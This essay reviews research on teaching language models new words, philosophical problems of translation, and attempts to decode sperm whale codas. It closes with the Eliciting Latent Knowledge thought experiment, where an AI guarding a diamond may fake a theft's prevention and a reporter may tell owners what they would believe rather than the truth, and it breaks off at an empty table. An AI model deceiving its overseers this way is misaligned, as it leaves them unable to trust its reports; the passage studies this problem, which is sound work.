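A word can also help a language model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three worked examples of a logical operation and asked them to complete a fourth. One operation was XOR, which gives 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved the models' accuracy much more than adding a description of the rule. With XNOR, which gives 1 when the digits match, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent books, so it probably appeared far more often in the models' training data.

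A name is therefore useful to a model only after the model has had plenty of experience with it. A model has even less experience with a newly coined word than with "XNOR", so somebody has to supply that experience.

A new word has one advantage over an old word with a new definition, in that it has no previous meaning to get in the way. *KoAGE* (2026), a set of tests on recent Korean coinages, hints at this. When researchers asked models how a familiar word had been formed, the models tended to keep their earlier analysis even when the prompt included the correct definition. This is indirect evidence at best, because the question was about the word's formation rather than its meaning.

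### Adding one word to a frozen model

Neologism learning is a method for giving a language model a new word along with the experience it needs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed it, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it more thoroughly that October. They mainly used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in a version with four billion parameters. The method works like this:

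1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary. A model represents each word or part of a word by an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the input for everything it computes. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Freeze all the other numbers in the model.
3. Collect questions and add a request containing the new word, such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~". Pair each question with one answer that has the desired quality and one that lacks it. Hewitt and colleagues used 700 questions, with three pairs of answers for each.
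4. Adjust the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the desired kind of answer.
5. Use the word in ordinary prompts, alone or combined with other words.

The training in step 4 minimises a quantity called the loss. Let a be the natural logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the desired answer, and let b be the same for the undesired answer. The loss is

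L = −ln σ(β(a − b)) − ln σ(βa)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant. The first term falls when the desired answer gains on the undesired one. The second falls when the desired answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, so the training can't succeed merely by making the undesired answer rarer. At first, a and b are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training brings a to 10 and b to −10, the loss drops to 0.15.

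Since only the new embedding changes, the model works exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The first trials, in the paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, used new words to teach Gemma what people wanted. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, an earlier version of Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly picked number, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. A new word for variety made the guesses much more diverse. Another new word got Gemma to write at a requested length far more often. It had never done so on the same questions when the prompt said "ensure".

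In the October study, Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple qualities and tested them on 100 new questions. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each kind of prompt closed. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so closing 98% of the gap means writing about two sentences. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

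| Quality of the answer | New word | Definition based on the model's own account | Best one-word synonym from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

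The new words worked well for all the simpler concepts except long answers. They also worked for four of five more complicated themes, such as references to islands.

### Asking the model what the word means

The last two columns of the table come from asking Gemma to explain the new words, a method Hewitt and colleagues call self-verbalization. Gemma was trained only on examples of the kind of answer each word names, never on a description of them. Yet when asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

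A model's explanations of its own words may be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues tested them with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. For the one-word synonyms, they asked for "a detailed answer" or "a lengthy answer". For the longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini, a more powerful Google model, turn the replies into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the new words did.

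Anyone who can type a prompt can do this check, whereas checking a model's report of an injected thought requires access to its activations.

But a definition can pass the test and still mean something different from the word. The definition for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word did. It specified an unhelpful or slightly confused tone, and answers that were often a single random word or a string of characters. This leaves out clearly stated mistakes, such as saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The test measured only how wrong the answers were. A stricter version would also check whether people could tell the answers produced by the definition from those produced by the word.

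Gemini's part in writing the definitions is another complication. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the definition of the word for frequent use of "like" on how often Gemma wrote "like" in its replies. If so, the definition would not be Gemma's own explanation of the word.

### A "lack" answer

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word trained on single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma wrote 15.8 sentences on average instead of 42.9. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than the words "mascarpone", "coffee", "ladyfingers" and "repeat". The same phrase also reduced the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word.

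Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models the same way as another expression, although people see no connection between the two. They found others. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering. Asking for "a record answer" did nothing to shorten the replies, so not every odd word has such an effect. Some sensible synonyms also failed. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the word that produced long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made its replies slightly shorter.

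The researchers themselves judged "lack" to be an odd synonym and didn't ask other people what a "lack answer" might be. Some people might well guess that it is an answer with most things missing. Most would probably ask what the phrase meant, whereas the models went ahead without asking. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so similar training may explain why they react alike.

Still, "lack" is an ordinary English word, and a person could talk with Gemma for months without any sign that the two of them use it differently. They use it the same way in "the soup lacks salt", and the difference appears only in an unusual phrase. The agents in the Talking Heads experiment had the same problem with "bozopite", whose two meanings differed only for tall, narrow shapes. Agreement on common uses of a word is good evidence about those uses but much weaker evidence about rare ones. We can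 usually guess how another person will apply a word to a new case because we would apply it the same way ourselves. With a model, it is safer to test the phrase than to guess.

### New words compared with retraining

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared new words with fine-tuning, in which engineers change a model's behaviour by training it further. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained one word for answers under 50 words ("~short") and another for answers suited to schoolchildren ("~kidmode"). Each new word required training 4,096 numbers. The fine-tuning method, itself designed to train relatively few numbers, required 3.4 million and took about 60% longer.

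| Method | Average length for "~short" (words) | Gap closed | Child-friendliness for "~kidmode" (out of 10) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Instruction in plain English | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

The fine-tuned model did badly on length because it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit, though its median answer was only 75.5 words long. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and didn't look for the best ones for fine-tuning, so they call the comparison limited.

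The new word seems to have become part of the model's language to some extent. "Not ~kidmode" produced a more technical answer than "~kidmode", and "anti-~kidmode" an even more technical one. But when Park and colleagues used both new words together, most of the child-friendliness disappeared. When they asked Mistral about "~kidmode", it also made up words of its own, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at writing "~kidmode", a word the model had hardly ever had to produce.

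The plain instruction did about as well as the new word on length and clearly better on child-friendliness, which supports the objection that existing words are enough. But Park and colleagues had used the same instruction to generate the training examples, so the concept started out as an English sentence, and a new word can hardly be expected to improve on the sentence that defines it. A fairer test would use a concept that nobody can put into a sentence.

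### Words for a machine's own concepts

Most of the words in these experiments name things people understand well, such as brevity and flattery, but two come closer to naming something only the machine has.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained one of these words to capture Gemma's taste. They had Gemma write and rate several answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced a tiramisu recipe in effusive language. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. Still, the word revealed that Gemma rates its own refusals poorly, which a person can learn by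 reading a few examples.

The other word, "likely", comes from the October study. It stands for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than it would to a reference answer. People who can state this definition still can't tell which of two answers is more "likely" by reading them. Hewitt and colleagues compared using the new word with putting five examples in the prompt. The new word produced "likely" answers 67% of the time, and the examples 28%. For short answers, which anyone can recognise, the examples did better, with 92% against 74%.

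They trained "likely" together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, so the three could be combined. When they asked for all three qualities at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the examples. This is the best evidence so far that a new word can convey something hard to convey otherwise. However, the word conveyed a fact about one model to another model, and people still could not recognise a "likely" answer.

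To talk about such concepts, both parties must be able to use the new word. Hewitt and colleagues' models could read their new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) removed this obstacle by also training the model to produce the word when it recognised the corresponding behaviour. Berthon and colleagues trained words for skills, such as steps in manipulating strings of digits, and found that words learned separately could work together. In the last two studies, only models learned the words.

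Nobody seems to have published a corresponding study in which people learn a word for a machine's concept and then use it. The nearest recent work is about human slang. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) examines how well AI tools help non-native speakers with new expressions from the internet. Those learners, however, can ask a person who uses the expression, and it refers to something in human life.

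The chess study could be extended to fill this gap. Two groups of strong players would learn one of AlphaZero's concepts from the same positions, but only one group would also get a new name for it. Each player would then tell a partner from the same group, in as few words as possible, which of several positions the concept applied to. If the name does more than save time, the partners who have it should also make fewer mistakes and do better when the concept is combined with another one. AlphaZero's choice of move would show whether partners who agreed had learned its concept or shared a different idea.

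## Partners with no common language

The chess grandmasters shared a game with AlphaZero, and the researchers who taught Gemma new words could question it in English. Partners with no common language can't agree on the rules of a game or ask each other what a word means. Philosophers usually discuss this situation by imagining a linguist in a remote village. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about it, and biologists face it when they try to understand what whales are telling each other.

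### The linguist and the rabbit

The best-known example of partners with no common language comes from the philosopher Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist arrives among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a villager says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" with and without a rabbit in view and noting when the villagers agree.

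The villagers would agree on the same occasions if "gavagai" meant a brief stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts. In the passage reprinted in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine points out that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes that the villager is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

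Further questions don't settle the matter. The linguist has to translate "same" before pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the villagers' word means "part of the same animal as", they will say yes even if "gavagai" means an attached rabbit part. The linguist can offset a change in the translation of one word by changing the translation of another. EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine* summarises Quine's thesis that two ways of translating a language can both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still not be equivalent.

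This ambiguity matters less in practice than it may seem. Someone who thinks of a rabbit as a whole animal and someone who thinks of it as a set of attached rabbit parts would set the same trap and expect the same catch. The robots' word "bozopite" also had two meanings, but a tall, narrow shape was enough to reveal the difference. Quine chose alternatives that no one could tell apart by seeing more rabbits. A working linguist would worry more about whether "gavagai" means "animal", "white" or "dinner", which more examples can settle.

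If Quine is right, two people could have different concepts all their lives and never fail to communicate. His argument is therefore evidence against the claim that partners need the same concepts to communicate, though he was arguing against the idea that words have determinate meanings.

### Why an interpreter has to assume agreement

Quine's linguist assumed that the villagers could see the rabbit and were telling the truth. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can interpret a speaker without making many such assumptions. An interpreter needs to know something about what people believe to work out what their sentences mean, but has to understand their sentences to find out what they believe. The interpreter can only begin by assuming that most of what they hold true is true, as far as the interpreter can tell. Philosophers call this the principle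 of charity.

Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in the position of the smaller one. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the best explanation is that they use "yawl" differently, not that they misjudged the mast's position. A person could interpret a robot with a thermal camera in the same way. If it keeps calling a polished kettle "dark" in a brightly lit kitchen, it is more likely to mean something else by "dark" than to be wrong about the light.

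Davidson's principle of charity leaves room for errors that an interpreter can explain. When the vision software in Liu and colleagues' naming game called an apple a "pear", it made more sense to conclude that the software often failed to recognise fruit than that it was right and its word "pear" sometimes meant an apple.

Davidson uses the principle of charity to attack the idea that some speakers might have concepts so different from ours that we could translate none of what they say. He considers an attempt to reach such concepts in stages, where we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different for us to translate directly. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. We would have only the Saturnian's word for it, and we might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if an AI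 claimed to understand whales but couldn't explain to us what they meant.

He concludes that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. This could mean that all speakers have largely the same world model as we do, or only that we could never recognise a speaker who didn't.

The argument supports only the weaker conclusion, because charity is a rule for interpreters, and a partner we fail to interpret may still have a rich and accurate world model. Davidson does not claim that all speakers share one scheme. He writes that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are one either.

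To reach the stronger conclusion, he would have to show that nothing counts as a language unless we could translate it. He argues for this by saying that a foreign scheme would have to be largely true yet untranslatable, but that we have no grasp of what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translating it into a language we know.

One reply is that success can be evidence of truth. Suppose two machines exchange signals that nobody can translate, and afterwards both avoid storms that no human forecaster predicted. That would be good evidence that the signals carried accurate information about the weather. Davidson could answer that smoke also carries information about fire, and smoke isn't a language. But whether or not we call the signals a language, the machines would be communicating and we couldn't join in.

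Even the weaker conclusion requires less agreement than people might think. Most of the beliefs an interpreter has to share with a speaker are ordinary ones, such as that rabbits run or that it is raining. Davidson also accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as enough succeeds elsewhere to show where the failures are. Blind people's talk about colour fits this description well, since they agree with sighted people about enough to make it clear which facts some of them lack.

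### If a lion could talk

Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to have expected much less of translation. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, after his death. He doesn't explain the remark, and readers disagree about what he meant.

Many read Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion as a claim about meaning. He thought that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as giving orders, bargaining and telling jokes. A lion takes part in none of these, so its words would have no place in our lives even if they sounded like English. But lions, like people, hunt, rest, fight and look after their young. On this reading, we should be able to understand a lion on those subjects, and the remark is too sweeping.

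Others interpret Wittgenstein's remark about the lion in light of the sentences just before it, which describe a traveller who has mastered the language of a foreign country but still cannot make sense of the people because their traditions are entirely strange. If the lion is another example of this, we might translate its sentences correctly and still not see why it said them, or whether it was joking. This reading fits the context better and makes the remark compatible with Davidson's view that speakers must be translatable.

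The philosopher Daniel Dennett, unlike Wittgenstein, thought we could understand a talking lion perfectly well, but that its mind would differ so much from other lions' minds that it could tell us little about them. Similarly, an animal trained to use human signs may show what its species can learn, but that doesn't tell us what its wild relatives communicate to each other.

### Trying every translator

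Quine's linguist and Wittgenstein's traveller both want to know what other people mean, but someone who only wants to get something done may not need to know. In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) developed a mathematical theory to determine whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully "without any common language or background". *A theory of goal-oriented communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2012) extended this work from one particular goal to goals in general.

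In the theory, a user wants to achieve a goal, and a server may be able to help. The user also needs what Goldreich and colleagues call sensing, the ability to check whether it is making progress towards the goal.

In the first version of the theory, the user wanted a more powerful server to solve a hard computational problem. Suppose a user wants to know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. It can't work this out, but it can check an answer by multiplying. It has no idea which messages the server understands, so it proceeds like this:

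1. It lists all possible translators, starting with the shortest. A translator here is a program that turns the user's request into messages, and the server's replies into two numbers.
2. It puts its request to the server through the first translator on the list, and gives up if nothing has come back after a set time.
3. It multiplies the two numbers that it gets.
4. If the result is 8,633, it stops. Otherwise, it tries the next translator.

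Most translators will produce gibberish, but the user rejects any answer that fails the check. If a translator on the list works, the user will eventually reach it and get 89 and 97. The general theorem is that a user with reliable sensing can achieve without an interpreter anything it could achieve with one.

The drawback is the time it takes. *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-line Learning* (2011) points out that the number of tries can grow exponentially with the length of the translator. A 20-bit translator is one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates of that length, so finding it at one try per second would take up to 12 days. Finding a 40-bit translator would take up to about 35,000 years.

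Even 40 bits is very short. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 words to 20 meanings, so a dictionary of that size takes about 61 bits. But if the user can check one word at a time, it needs at most 190 tries, because it can rule out a meaning for the first word without guessing the other 19. Feedback on small steps is therefore far more useful than a single verdict at the end. Some servers don't give such feedback, and if a server ignores everyone who doesn't start with the right 20-bit password, no strategy can do better than trying passwords.

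### What replaces a shared language

The theorem does not require the user and server to share words or experiences. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010) states that the user can achieve its goal if the server is helpful and the user can sense its progress. A server is helpful if a user that speaks its language could achieve the goal with it. The server can use any language. It must also remain helpful after any number of failed attempts, but a person would probably stop responding after a million messages of gibberish.

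The user's check has to be reliable. If a user trusted replies like the "Got it" from Chai and colleagues' robot, it would stop at the first translator that produced such a reply. Goldreich and colleagues show that in some settings, sensing is necessary as well as sufficient. Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, sum up these conditions by saying that the two parties' goals must be "verifiable and compatible".

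Many goals are hard to verify. A user can check the factors of a number but has no similar test for whether a stranger's opinion is honest. The user also may not learn what the server means. A user that wants a rabbit and gets one has succeeded whether its translator renders "gavagai" as "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts".

The theory thus supports the weakest version of the claim about shared world models, that partners need only a task with feedback. More common ground can still reduce the number of attempts, and *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* tries to do this by using what the two parties expect of each other. A user who tries the most likely translators first, and who gave the right one a probability of q, needs at most 1/q tries. If the right translator is 20 bits long and the user gave it a chance of one in a thousand, the user needs at most a thousand tries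 instead of a million. Two people who meet without a common language have very good expectations of each other, because each can guess that the other is probably asking for food, directions or a price.

### Choosing the most plausible translation

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask whether a listener who has only recordings, and so can't try anything out on the speaker, could still learn to translate. Software can already learn to translate between English and French with little or no text available in both languages, partly because English and French speakers write about much the same things. Whales don't communicate about some common human topics, such as smartphones, so a translator can't expect their translated messages to resemble ordinary English.

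Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale, and they count a translation as correct if it matches hers. Where English has no words for something, she might have to write "(something about echolocation)". They add in a footnote that she might be able to do better, since people born blind understand verbs of seeing so well.

The learner doesn't have a mermaid. Instead it has a prior, ρ, which gives every English text y a probability ρ(y) according to how plausible it is as a translation. The learner considers a family of translators f and looks for the one that makes its m recordings x₁ to xₘ most plausible as a whole. In other words, it maximises

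ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

A language model could supply the prior if someone told it what the texts were about. Goldwasser and colleagues had GPT-3 assess an invented whale message in which the speaker has just returned from the reef and mentions the many sea turtles there. GPT-3 gave the message a probability of about 10⁻²². In another version, the speaker asks after its mother and has returned from the ocean basin, but the turtles are still at the reef. The first half was just as plausible by itself, but the whole message was about 10,000 times less likely because its halves no longer fitted together. Moving the turtles to the basin raised the probability only to about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because GPT-3 had learned that sea turtles don't live there.

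A translator can therefore make a mistake sound plausible once, but has trouble keeping it up over many messages.

### Why a richer language is easier to translate

Goldwasser and colleagues worked out how many mistakes such a learner would make in two simplified models of language. In the first, each sentence states which animal eats which. In their Welsh example, the learner has four English sentences: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimplike animals). It also has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

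"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does the same. "Eog" is the only other animal name that appears with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "bennog" for "herring". These guesses are roughly correct, and the learner didn't need to see a fish or a translated sentence to make them.

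In this model, the share of mistranslated sentences is, with 99% probability and up to a constant factor, at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of animals in the English sentences, and r is the number in the other language's sentences. m is the number of recorded sentences, and d is the average number of facts per animal. The common ground α runs from 0, if the two languages' facts about who eats whom are unrelated, to 1, if they agree completely.

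More recordings reduce the second term but not the first, which falls only if the two sides agree on more facts or there are more facts to agree on. If α halves, d must quadruple to compensate.

A more complex language should be easier to translate, because more facts leave fewer ways to match the two sets of words. The names on an evenly spaced colour wheel fit the colours in many ways, because the wheel looks the same from every position. A food web in which sharks eat each other and herring eat only tiny crustaceans is much less symmetrical, so fewer matches fit.

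The second model assumes nothing about how sentences are built. Some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and a wrong translator will eventually turn a real message into nonsense. Suppose one text in ten is nonsense, and a bad translator gets one message in ten wrong. Over 2,000 messages it makes about 200 mistakes, and the chance that none of them is nonsense is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Even with a million such translators, about as many as 20 bits can distinguish, the learner will very probably rule them all out. It still has to check the candidates, but it can do this on a computer without involving the other party.

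Goldwasser and colleagues tested their theorems only on artificial languages, and the language about animals covered at most ten animals. They assume that the right translator is among the candidates and that the prior never gives that translator's output a probability of zero. The theorems show how much data a learner would need, but not that any computer could search through the candidates in reasonable time.

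The prior is the most questionable part of the method. It works like Davidson's charity, since the learner picks the translation on which the speakers make the most sense to us. It also handles "gavagai" as Quine's linguist did, because "look, attached rabbit parts" is very implausible English. If whales have something to communicate that English speakers would find bizarre, the prior will favour a more ordinary translation over the correct one. So the method depends on a partly shared world model, though a rich language can make up for a modest overlap.

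Goldwasser and colleagues also raise the possibility that two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Neither would have reason to suspect a mistake as long as they only talked.

### What the clicks of sperm whales show so far

Goldwasser and her co-authors belong to Project CETI, a non-profit organisation that studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. These whales communicate with codas, short groups of clicks that sound different from the clicks they use to find prey. One common coda is two slow clicks followed by three quick ones. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) write in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* that whales probably learn codas from each other, and that different clans use different types. Biologists have good evidence that codas signal which clan a whale belongs to, but nobody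 has yet shown that a coda refers to anything, such as squid or a boat.

Much of the recent work looks for further structure in sperm whale codas. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues at Project CETI described a "phonetic alphabet" with four features. Rhythm and tempo belong to single codas. Rubato (a gradual change in the length of codas during an exchange) and ornamentation (an extra click) appear only in a series of codas. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks* reports that the study used 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales.

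Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, checked some of these claims by comparing the same recordings with altered copies in which the timing of one whale's codas no longer depended on another's. Rubato was real, since the length of codas drifted more smoothly than chance would explain. But the altered copies showed the same match in tempo between whales, so that match is not evidence that whales adjust their tempo to each other. The pattern in ornamentation appeared only when he divided the recordings into sequences in certain ways.

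Cordivari also found that the exchanges resemble human conversation less than people had thought. About 25% of successive codas overlapped, compared with about 16% in the altered copies. A whale began a coda within two seconds after another whale finished in only 13.6% of cases, compared with 23.4% in the copies. The whales seem either to call at the same time or to wait longer than chance would predict. The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and its timing results assume that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, since sound takes time to travel between them.

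### Are there vowels in the codas?

The most disputed claim is about the sound of the clicks themselves. Beguš, a linguist, got the idea from a neural network that had learned to imitate codas and varied their frequencies as if the frequencies carried information. He and his colleagues removed the pauses between clicks and analysed 1,214 codas with the methods phoneticians use for vowels. Some codas had one strong resonance, at about 5,800 hertz, and others had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. The researchers named the first type the a-coda vowel and the second the i-coda vowel. Most codas stayed one type throughout, which the researchers take as a sign that the whales control the difference.

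In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, several marine biologists disagree about how to interpret a vowel-like pattern in whale clicks. Luke Rendell thinks it may be a recording artefact, because each click contains several pulses that can produce ripples in the signal, and he sees no evidence that whales respond to it. Stephanie King thinks it more likely reflects how aroused a whale is. Denise Herzing finds the pattern worth exploring but objects to the word "vowel", since readers may infer that whales have something like human language. Beguš replies that his team has found the pattern in other laboratories' recordings, though it had not yet published this result. His colleague Shane Gero agrees that the pattern might encode emotional state.

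A blogger without specialist training analysed the published data in *How articulate are the whales* and expected the pattern to disappear when he changed the settings. But in more than half of the variations he tried, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. He therefore accepts the pattern but attributes it to interference between a click and its echo inside the whale's head. In 22% of the codas, the clicks were not all of the same type, and he thinks this change is too quick for a whale to control. Commenters replied that a whale might well have time to adjust between clicks, and that a fixed echo wouldn't explain the change either.

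Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, have since reported that the two types also behave like human vowels. ScienceAlert reports that, in 3,948 codas from 15 whales, a-codas lasted longer than i-codas, i-codas came in short and long forms, and neighbouring codas influenced each other. These regularities make a simple recording fault less likely, but a bodily cause that varies with the whale's arousal or the type of coda might also produce some of them. The team compares the codas with Mandarin, in which tone can change the meaning of a word, but acknowledges, as quoted by SoylentNews, that the meanings of codas "have not been established".

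### What the two theories imply for whales

Under Goldwasser and colleagues' theory, whale communication would be easier to translate if codas formed a rich system of statements about the world. The complexity in the theorem concerns what is communicated, such as the facts about animals that d counts in the Welsh example. Every new feature that linguists find increases the number of different codas, but a signal could have thousands of variants and convey only who is calling and in what mood. There would then be no food web or similar structure to match with English.

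A translator might still turn such codas into fluent English, because it is built to produce the most plausible text it can. Researchers could test for this as Cordivari did, by also running the translator on shuffled recordings. If the shuffled codas yield equally sensible messages about reefs and turtles, the sense comes from the translator's prior.

People and whales have some common ground, since both are mammals that live in families, look after their young and notice boats. But whales spend most of their time hunting by sonar in the dark, and the texts used to train the prior contain little about what that is like.

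In goal-oriented communication, the researcher is the user and the whale is the server. The researcher could play a coda through an underwater speaker and watch how the whales respond. SoylentNews reports that sperm whales spend about ten minutes of every hour near the surface. At one try per surfacing, day and night, testing a million translators would take about 120 years. Matching 20 codas to 20 known meanings, one pair at a time, would take at most 190 clear results, which is far more realistic. Beguš hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping.

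However, the researcher would have to know the possible meanings in advance, and a whale's reaction is seldom clear. A whale that turns away may have understood the message, disliked the loudspeaker or been about to leave anyway. A whale also doesn't have to be helpful in the theorem's sense, and it might ignore a stranger's codas even if they were correct.

### How to test a translation on an animal

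In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, Yovel and Rechavi (2023) think AI is unlikely to let people have real conversations with animals. They see three obstacles. First, a program can generate new animal sounds, but it is hard to determine in what context an animal would use them, and people judge this from within their own umwelt, the world as their senses present it. Second, programs pick up accidental correlations, so only controlled experiments on how animals respond can confirm a translation. Third, animals communicate mostly in a few kinds of situations, such as alarm and courtship, so people could talk to them about little else.

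Three conditions have been proposed for meeting the challenge of communicating with an animal through a machine. The machine has to use the animal's own signals without teaching it new ones, as ScienceAlert reports. It has to do so in several contexts, and the animal has to respond measurably as it would to a member of its own species.

People have partly succeeded in communicating with honeybees. A bee that has found food performs a dance whose angle indicates the food's direction and whose duration indicates its distance. Biologists worked this out by checking where the other bees flew, and researchers have since used mechanical bees to send some real bees in the intended direction. This meets the conditions about signals and response, but only in one context. It also shows that people can learn what a signal is for without sharing the sender's senses. People can hardly see the polarisation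 of light, which bees can use to find the direction of the sun, but people and bees can both find the flowers.

Whale researchers have less evidence because they rarely see what a whale does underwater, but they have begun to link codas to circumstances. Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the intervals between their clicks and used one pattern more than another when ships were nearby. These changes could be a message about ships, a sign of stress or a way of being heard above the engines.

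Suppose researchers found that whales often produced a certain coda just before a dive. It might mean "I'm diving", "come with me" or "look after the calf", or it might only reflect the effort of getting ready. Researchers could not tell which from the recordings, just as Quine's linguist could not settle the meaning of "gavagai" by watching rabbits. But each meaning calls for a different response from a listener, so an experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could first check whether whales produce the coda less often when no other whale is near, which would suggest that they intend it for a listener. They could then play it to resting whales, along with a different coda of the same length and loudness. If the whales dived only after the first coda, "come with me" would be the better translation. If one of them regularly moved towards the calf instead, "look after the calf" would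 be better.

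## An AI whose concepts may not translate into ours

Biologists can test their translation of a whale's coda by playing the coda to other whales and watching how they respond. People may have no such check when they question an AI that understands its surroundings better than they do. The AI might answer in fluent English, and the people questioning it could not tell whether it was reporting what it knows or only what they would believe anyway.

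### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault is full of sensors and devices that its owners don't know how to operate, but they can watch the room through a camera.

Part of the AI is a predictor. It predicts what the camera will show next, given the pictures so far and a possible series of actions. The AI searches through many series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for the owners to follow, so they judge each plan by its video alone. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look just as good to them as one that stops the thief.

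The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it couldn't work out what the camera would show. The owners want to use that information to find out whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, so they add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

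The predictor may have a different ontology, or set of concepts, from the owners. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people think of the diamond as being inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. A reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator could search those points for the diamond and convert its position into the owners' terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, looks only at the actions and the video and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

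| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
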